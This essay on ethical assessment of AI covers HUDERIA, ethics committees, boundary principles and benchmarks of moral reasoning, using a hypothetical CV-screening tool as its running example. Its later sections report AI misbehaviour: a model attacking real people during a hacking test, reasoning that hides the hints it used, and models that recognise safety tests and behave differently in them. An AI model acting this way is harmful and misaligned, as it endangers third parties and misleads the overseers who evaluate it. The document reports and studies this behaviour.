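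One objection to this procedure is that stakeholders' views are not moral arguments. Of the employer's 12,000 applicants, 11,400 have no career break, and each of them has a slightly better chance if the tool marks down the other 600, so a majority could favour an unfair deduction. Defenders can reply that the vendor is gathering considerations, not counting votes, and that affected people know things the vendor doesn't, such as how hard it is to get a second interview after three years at home. This is a good reply about facts, but it doesn't settle disagreements about values. A utilitarian might accept the nine lost interviews that someone with a strict view of duty would reject, and the standard leaves it to the organisation to rank the values. An outsider can read and criticise the ranking, but can't tell from the procedure whether it is right.

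### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The current text, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), has four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The organisation describes the system and its setting, lists factors that make harm more likely, and maps the possible effects on people's rights. It then decides whether the system needs closer study, or should not go ahead at all.
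2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It identifies the people affected, especially those with little influence over the system, and chooses how to involve them. The assessors also consider how their own background and position might limit what they notice.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each effect, they estimate its probability and its severity, which combines how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether anyone can reverse it.
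4. **Mitigation plan.** They prefer avoiding a harm to reducing it, reducing it to restoring people to their earlier position, and restoring them to paying compensation.

As part of the decision on whether to go ahead, assessors consider a set of "zero questions", including whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the effects would be equitable across groups, and whether the organisation has the people and money to deal with the risks.

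Suppose Alder and Birch both apply HUDERIA before adopting the tool. Alder can answer the question about existing methods, because it estimated that recruiters alone would wrongly reject 30 people with career breaks. Birch never looked for such a figure, so it must either obtain one or leave the answer blank. A reader of the two assessments would learn whether each organisation had an estimate of the recruiters' errors, which the registers omit.

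Assessors who consider reversibility would also notice that some of the nine people would recover from a lost interview much sooner than others. Neither employer considered that a recruiter could read the nine CVs in an hour and a half and invite the good candidates to interview for the next vacancy. This would fit the preference for restoring people over paying them, and it is possible because the test that counts the lost interviews compares each CV with an edited copy, which identifies the nine people by name. Alder's managers reasoned sincerely but considered too few alternatives.

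HUDERIA also covers some risks that company registers miss. Assessors may consider whether a system adds to wider harm when other organisations use similar systems, such as when most local employers use the same hiring tool.

HUDERIA's main weakness is that almost everything in it is optional. It is not binding, even on countries that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Users may change the order of the elements or leave some out, so Birch could skip every part it found awkward and still truthfully say that it had used HUDERIA. Users also decide whether to involve stakeholders and how to combine the four variables into a level of risk.

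*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes how Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation tried the method in 2024 and 2025. Each participating company got a mentor with legal expertise. The products included video analytics, a fitness app, a career-planning tool and software that fills in doctors' reports. Participants asked for basic training in human rights, guidance on meeting the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how severe a harm is for different groups. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme in which companies can test products with official advice.

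Leslie and Klymchuk call the feedback strikingly constructive. Both have a stake in the project, since Leslie is a professor at a university that helped develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a deputy minister at the ministry. They give no example of a product that changed because of the assessment, and the pilot had no comparison group. The pilot is evidence that companies can use the method with a mentor's help. The request for examples of severity suggests that the companies found the method hard to apply consistently.

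### Review by an ethics committee

Medical researchers have long had to submit their plans to an ethics committee, which can approve a study, reject it or ask for changes. Unlike a form, a committee can ask follow-up questions. If someone asked Birch's managers what an applicant loses by not getting an interview, the managers would have to admit that they had never discussed it, invent an answer or find out.

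China now requires such reviews for some AI work. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial rules under which reviewers focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The organisation's own committee or an outside service centre considers whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable.

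Three kinds of system then need a further review by outside experts, who have 30 days to respond. The first kind combines humans and machines and strongly affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. The second can mobilise public opinion. The third makes decisions with a high degree of autonomy in settings where safety or health is at risk. Projects that already have regulatory approval can be exempt, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). A tool that scores CVs doesn't clearly belong to any of the three groups, so its review would probably end with the developer's own committee or the service centre.

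Which reasons a committee accepts as good depends on who writes its terms. Under the 2025 draft of the Chinese rules, committees were to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, according to the summary accompanying *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer could have good moral reasons for building a tool that helps people criticise officials and still fail that review.

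In May the industry ministry launched a pilot to work out the details. It is meant to produce more than five standards, a database of cases, and technical tools, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

The experience of medical committees suggests that AI committees will disagree and take a long time. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported how 43 sites in the American health system for veterans reviewed the same observational study. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Many of these differences were about procedure rather than ethics. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

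Committees may spend little time on the most important question, which is how the risks compare with the benefits. *Ethical Issues Involved with the Analysis of Risks and Benefits*, a chapter on research ethics, reports that committees tend to discuss both only briefly and get little guidance on weighing them.

Defenders of these procedures can reply that disagreement is no reason to avoid discussion. *Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2021), a chapter on the regulation of health research, argues that trying to weigh risks and benefits objectively is ultimately futile. If so, careful people will sometimes reach different conclusions, and readers will learn more from a committee's recorded dissent than from a single averaged score in a register. A database of past cases, like the one planned in China, could make decisions more consistent, although consistent decisions can still be wrong.

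The complaint about slowness is easier to answer. An organisation can save full review for systems that could do serious harm, as HUDERIA's first element allows, and a deadline like China's 30 days limits the delay. Companies can also prepare cases better. *The Principle-at-Risk Analysis (PaRA)* (Nemat, Becker and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include employees of the German company Merck, presents a method for connecting a company's ethical principles to the work of its advisory panel. Managers can still ignore a panel that only advises them.

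### Uses excluded before any weighing

All these procedures let an organisation weigh benefits against harms at some point, so it might justify almost anything if the benefit is large enough. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes ruling out some uses before this weighing begins.

The proposal has two stages. An organisation first excludes any use that fails a minimum condition, however well that use would score in the second stage. A use fails, for instance, if it materially infringes fundamental rights, is clearly discriminatory or gives people no independent way to correct errors. The organisation must set these conditions in advance, and it may not treat a condition as met when the evidence is missing. It then compares the remaining options on accuracy, errors by group, quality of explanation and other criteria, and records its reasons and any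 dissent.

The forbidden-boundary principle applies the same idea to what an AI system may do. The organisation specifies the system's permitted purposes and powers in advance, and excludes acts that seriously infringe human rights or escape proper supervision, however useful they would be. Ahn compares this to the Garden of Eden, where Adam and Eve may eat from every tree but one. A separate monitor checks each action before the system carries it out, then allows it, holds it for review or stops it. An agent about to email 10,500 rejections would have to wait until an authorised person approved them.

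A borderline case is more useful to examine than an obvious abuse. The vendor's $2,000 upgrade cuts wrongful rejections from nine a year to two. Suppose it works by guessing from each CV why the person took a career break, so it can ignore breaks for illness or childcare. The tool would then infer something about the health or family life of 600 people a year, for their own benefit but without asking them.

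Seven saved interviews are worth $7,000 to applicants, which leaves $5,000 after the cost, or about $8.30 for each of the 600 people. If the organisation only weighs costs against benefits, the upgrade is worthwhile unless an unwanted guess about someone's private life is worse than losing $8.30. Nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on that harm, and an organisation with a firm boundary against such guesses doesn't need one.

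The outcome still depends on how the boundary is worded. A rule of "never infer an applicant's health" prohibits the upgrade, while "never use an applicant's health against her" allows it. Ahn rejects discriminatory uses of sensitive data but accepts limited protective ones, so the proposal doesn't settle the case. Words such as "materially" and "seriously" leave similar room for judgement. The weighing now happens when somebody draws the boundary.

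There are still good reasons to do it then. People who set a rule before they know which product it will block have less opportunity to bend it. The ban on assuming that a condition is met would also force the employer to find out how often the guesses are wrong and whether applicants can correct them. A firm boundary also encourages people to look for another way. For example, the application form could include an optional box for explaining a career break, which might save most of the seven interviews without any guessing.

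Ahn has not built or tested any of this, and says so. Like other bans, the principle would not distinguish Alder from Birch, but an auditor can check compliance with a clear boundary without knowing anyone's motives.

### Reasons written afterwards

Birch could buy the tool first and complete any of these assessments later. Its compliance officer would fill in the role table, estimate how many people recruiters would reject, and describe the purchase as the result of the assessment.

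Dates and outside reviewers make this harder. If a committee must approve the tool before the employer signs a contract, a file created three months later is obviously suspect. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a different safeguard, a structured argument that critics can challenge step by step. The organisation must argue that the benefits are real or realistically achievable, and that the system causes no unjustified harm to any group that bears a risk. It must then address each group's remaining risks in a separate argument about justice. Birch could not rely on an overall total, because it would need to address applicants with two-column CVs specifically. A skilled writer could still produce a good argument that played no part in the decision.

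Defenders can also argue that reasons written too late to affect one decision may influence the next. Once Birch has worked out that a lost interview costs an applicant $1,000, its managers will find it harder to reject the next improvement on the grounds that it saves only $350 in legal costs. If they reject it anyway, the file will contain evidence against them.

An auditor can judge whether a procedure matters by checking what it has changed. If Birch's committee reviewed 25 projects and approved every one as submitted, the projects may have been excellent, but it is more likely that nobody paid attention to the reasons given. If the committee sent eight back and the managers can show what they altered, the reasons in those eight files probably had some effect. Managers could get around this check by planting small flaws for the committee to find, though that takes more effort than copying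 a sentence from Alder.

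## Tests of the moral reasoning of AI systems

When the screening tool gives an applicant 41 out of 100 and adds two sentences explaining the score, a language model has generated text containing some of the reasoning behind her rejection. The managers at Alder and Birch could answer every question about their own reasons without explaining that text.

The frameworks offer limited help. Under NIST's framework, the employer should check that the tool is valid and reliable, that people can find out how and why it produced a score, and that somebody oversees it. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of hiring tools. These requirements don't address whether the tool's moral reasons are good. The tool could explain clearly and accurately that it gave an applicant a low score because she took two years off to look after a child, which is a poor reason to turn her down.

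### Performance and competence

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether AI models can handle moral questions. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that its main distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A hiring tool that passes a good applicant because her CV resembles those of past employees shows moral performance in her case but not moral competence.

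According to the roadmap, competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A test covers a few hundred cases, but a system that helps allocate organ transplants will face many that no tester thought of.

Testing for competence is difficult, partly because models have been trained on most of the internet, including the standard moral dilemmas and what experts wrote about them. A good answer may therefore repeat something in the training data. May and his co-authors want new questions, designed so that the answer people might seem to want is wrong.

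Answers can also change with the format of the question. The roadmap cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

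The roadmap's main proposal is to test models by varying both the relevant and irrelevant details of a case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should take the party into account and ignore the day. Moral norms also differ between cultures. May and his co-authors do not expect a clever test to solve this problem, and they suggest an international effort to develop tests for different cultures.

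May said in April that he did not think current systems were morally competent, though future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable, arguing that the best models give more sophisticated and sensible answers to moral problems than most people would, and that they decide well which of millions of users' requests to refuse. This is mainly evidence of performance, but it is also some evidence of competence, because memorised answers would probably fail somewhere across so many different requests.

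### How MoReBench scores reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark from the University of Washington, Scale AI and other institutions, scores how a model reasons about a dilemma rather than which option it picks. Its 1,000 scenarios average 195 words. In 59% of them, the AI advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, the AI has to act itself, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

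Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set. The total is 23,018. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. On a scale where the best possible response gets 100 and the worst gets 0, the score is

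100 × (total weight of the satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all criteria)

with minus signs ignored. Suppose a shortened rubric for a hiring dilemma gives 3 points for noting that a career break reveals little about ability, 2 for weighing the applicant's claim against recruiters' time and 1 for a concrete next step, with −3 for guessing at her health. A response that does everything right except the weighing satisfies 7 of the 9 points and scores 78.

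Another language model decides which criteria a response meets. Two human experts who did the same job reached a kappa of 0.75, far above the 0.14 and 0.09 that raters in the Farsight study reached for the likelihood and severity of harms. People evidently agree more easily on whether a text mentions a consideration than on how likely or severe a harm is. Much of the potential for disagreement arises earlier, when an expert writes the rubric and decides what a good response should mention.

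Experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for 30 of the dilemmas to check that the rubrics reward good reasoning and not a favoured conclusion. Scores differed significantly by quality, and good arguments for opposite conclusions scored almost the same. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but most risk scores are checked less thoroughly.

### What the models scored

*MoReBench* tested fourteen models from 2025 on 500 of the scenarios and graded their thinking traces, the reasoning they write before they answer. The averages below come from the paper's table of results by model, where the figures are somewhat higher than those in its text.

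| What the criteria cover | Average satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% and 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% | 32.1% and 71.0% |
| Explaining how the considerations fit together | 47.9% | 26.9% and 65.1% |
| Giving practical help with the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0% and 71.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% and 85.5% |

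The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other, the central task in moral reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 32.3% for practical help, because it often recommended a "nuanced compromise" in its reasoning traces without giving concrete steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for fitting considerations together. In one scenario, it missed that a chess pupil who relies on an AI tutor may think less independently and therefore do worse in the next tournament.

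Some of these differences may come from what the graders could see. Open-weight models show their full traces, whereas companies such as OpenAI tend to release only a generated summary, which may omit considerations in the full trace. Trace length also affects scores. The largest model did not score highest in any of five model families, possibly because smaller models spell out more steps and so meet more criteria. A second version of the score adjusts for length by multiplying the result by 1,000 and dividing it by the average length in characters. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But the correction penalizes length so heavily that a trace scoring 60 in 4,000 characters ends up with 15, below the 20 given to a trace scoring 40 in 2,000 characters.

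The scores correlated only weakly (−0.245 to 0.216) with results on four other benchmarks, which measure user preference, expert knowledge, mathematics and coding. *MoReBench* concludes that these benchmarks cannot predict moral reasoning. With fourteen models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The results still give employers no reason to assume that a model with excellent coding scores will weigh applicants' claims well.

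A companion set of 150 examples tested whether models can reason within a given moral theory. The models averaged about 65% for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, 58% for virtue ethics and 57% for contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. A vendor that wants its tool to apply a particular theory can't assume that instructing it to do so will be enough.

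### Picking out what matters

Dilemmas written for tests usually contain little besides the facts that matter, but a document such as a CV contains hundreds of details and doesn't indicate which are morally relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) tested whether this difference affects how well models reason. It compared six models with non-experts and professional philosophers on five skills, including identifying relevant features, weighing them and recognising when information is missing. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant features were scattered among irrelevant details. The paper concludes that existing tests may overestimate models' moral reasoning because they leave out most of the irrelevant details.

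Most tests of AI moral reasoning don't examine the reasoning itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found too much emphasis on verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks also define moral competence differently, which leads to different conclusions about the same abilities. A vendor's claim that its model "passed a moral reasoning test" therefore provides little information, as does its claim to follow NIST's framework.

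The models in these studies are now old, but an incident in July 2026 provided evidence about a much stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During a test of its hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated the targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

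Mythos 5 could identify the morally relevant fact when asked, but it often acted as though the fact made no difference. A test of questions alone would not have revealed this.

### Whether the written reasons drove the answer

*MoReBench* tests whether a model identifies the relevant considerations and how well it weighs them. It does not test whether the model's written reasoning is faithful, which researchers define as reflecting what produced the answer and which they need experiments to determine.

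In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a user thinks the answer is C. If the hint made a model switch to C, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. At Claude's rate, the untreated hiring tool would have mentioned the career break in its reasons for only about 23 of the 90 people who lost an interview because of one.

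Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did. These figures are approximate, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of thinking traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Final answers are shorter, which explains some of the omissions. But a recruiter who sees only the tool's two-sentence explanation is reading the less reliable text, so an auditor should ask for the trace.

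*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' reasoning without using planted hints, which are artificial. For example, a model might use different reasoning to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models that write out long reasoning were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that suits hiring better and resembles the fidelity check in NIST's Playbook. The tester changes the factors that are decisive according to the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Developers can also use such checks in training to make written reasoning more faithful.

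This evidence may not remain available. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one set of trials, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports the same ability in two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

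A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so the effect on behaviour matters more than the awareness itself. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

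AI models can behave better or worse when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. When the model was told that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the sentence peralice gave the model also hinted at the test's purpose.

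Passing a test of moral reasoning is weaker evidence of competence if an incompetent tool can recognise the test and do better on it as a result. Suppose a competent tool passes 95% of the time and an incompetent one 30%. An employer that thinks either equally likely should be 76% confident that a tool that passes is competent. If the incompetent tool recognises half of the tests and does as well on those as the competent one, it passes 62.5% of the time, and the employer should be only 60% confident after a pass. Recognition weakens the evidence from a failure much less, lowering the employer's confidence that the tool is incompetent from 93% to 88%.

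Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's result is a reason for some caution, because a model that misjudges a test's purpose may behave worse in the test than in real use.

Testers can also make tests harder to recognise or study real use directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during deployment and adversarial audits. Hiring is one of the easier areas in which to disguise a test, because an auditor can mix edited CVs with the 12,000 real ones and little would distinguish them. A *MoReBench* dilemma is easier to recognise because it looks like an exam question.

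### Two tools in the risk register

Suppose the employer is choosing between two tools, Kestrel and Heron. On last year's 12,000 applications, both tools pass the same 1,500 people, so all their fairness metrics and counts of wrongful rejections are identical. The employer's application form now has an optional box for explaining a career break.

An auditor takes 200 job applications from people who took a career break to look after a parent, and makes two edited copies of each. In one copy, the break was a suspension for faking safety certificates, which matters because other people's safety depends on the job. In the other, the break starts in May instead of March, which should make no difference.

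| Edit | Appropriate response | Kestrel | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended for faking certificates | The reasons mention it | 188 of 200 | 62 of 200 |
| Break starts in May | The reasons stay the same | 194 of 200 | 121 of 200 |

The employer could enter the result for Heron like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Heron's reasons often ignore relevant details and respond to irrelevant ones |
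| Event | The reasons omit a morally relevant detail |
| Consequence | Heron may misjudge unusual applicants, and recruiters would not notice from its explanation |
| Likelihood | 69% of edited applications (6% for Kestrel) |
| Severity | 3 out of 5 |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Treatment | Buy Kestrel, or have recruiters read every application that explains a career break; repeat the test after each update |

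The entry shows that Kestrel's written reasons responded to this detail far more often than Heron's, a difference much too large to be due to chance. It also gives the employer reason to expect the tools to differ on unusual applicants, even though they agreed on every applicant last year.

It doesn't show that the reasons produced the scores. To test that, the auditor could remove the suspension from the 188 applications where Kestrel mentioned it and score them again. If the score rises in 150 of them, Kestrel probably cited something that made little difference in the other 38. The 69% also doesn't predict how many applicants Heron will misjudge. If three applicants a year have such a suspension, Heron's reasons would omit it for about two of them.

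The auditor also had to decide which facts were morally relevant. Faked safety certificates clearly are, but people would disagree about whether a tool should mention a twenty-year-old conviction for theft, and the same test would rank the tools in opposite orders depending on whose view the auditor adopted. Birch could also buy Kestrel purely on its lawyer's advice, so a good result for the tool would not be evidence of how the managers themselves reason.

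### Whether a tool's reasons matter

A manager could object that these tests are a distraction, because a screening tool's reasons don't matter if its results are right, just as people don't ask whether a points system has good motives. The employer owes duties to applicants, and a tool can neither keep nor break them. If Heron wrongly rejected five people a year and Kestrel nine, an employer that chose Kestrel for its better explanations would wrongly deny four more people an interview each year.

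This is convincing where the employer can check all the results, as it can when software converts CVs to plain text. The employer can't check the results for most of the applicants it rejects. Kestrel and Heron had the same results only on the applications that happened to arrive last year.

The manager could reasonably reply by proposing to edit the applications, compare the scores and ignore the written reasons. If a tool's score doesn't change when a faked certificate appears, that is a bad result regardless of the written reasons. This approach is mostly right for choosing between tools, and an employer with a small budget should test scores first.

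Written reasons remain useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test. An auditor who reads that Heron marked someone down for a break that began in May will know to try other dates, and applicants can point out factual errors. These reasons help only if they are true, so an employer that hasn't tested its tool's explanations shouldn't use them to defend a rejection.
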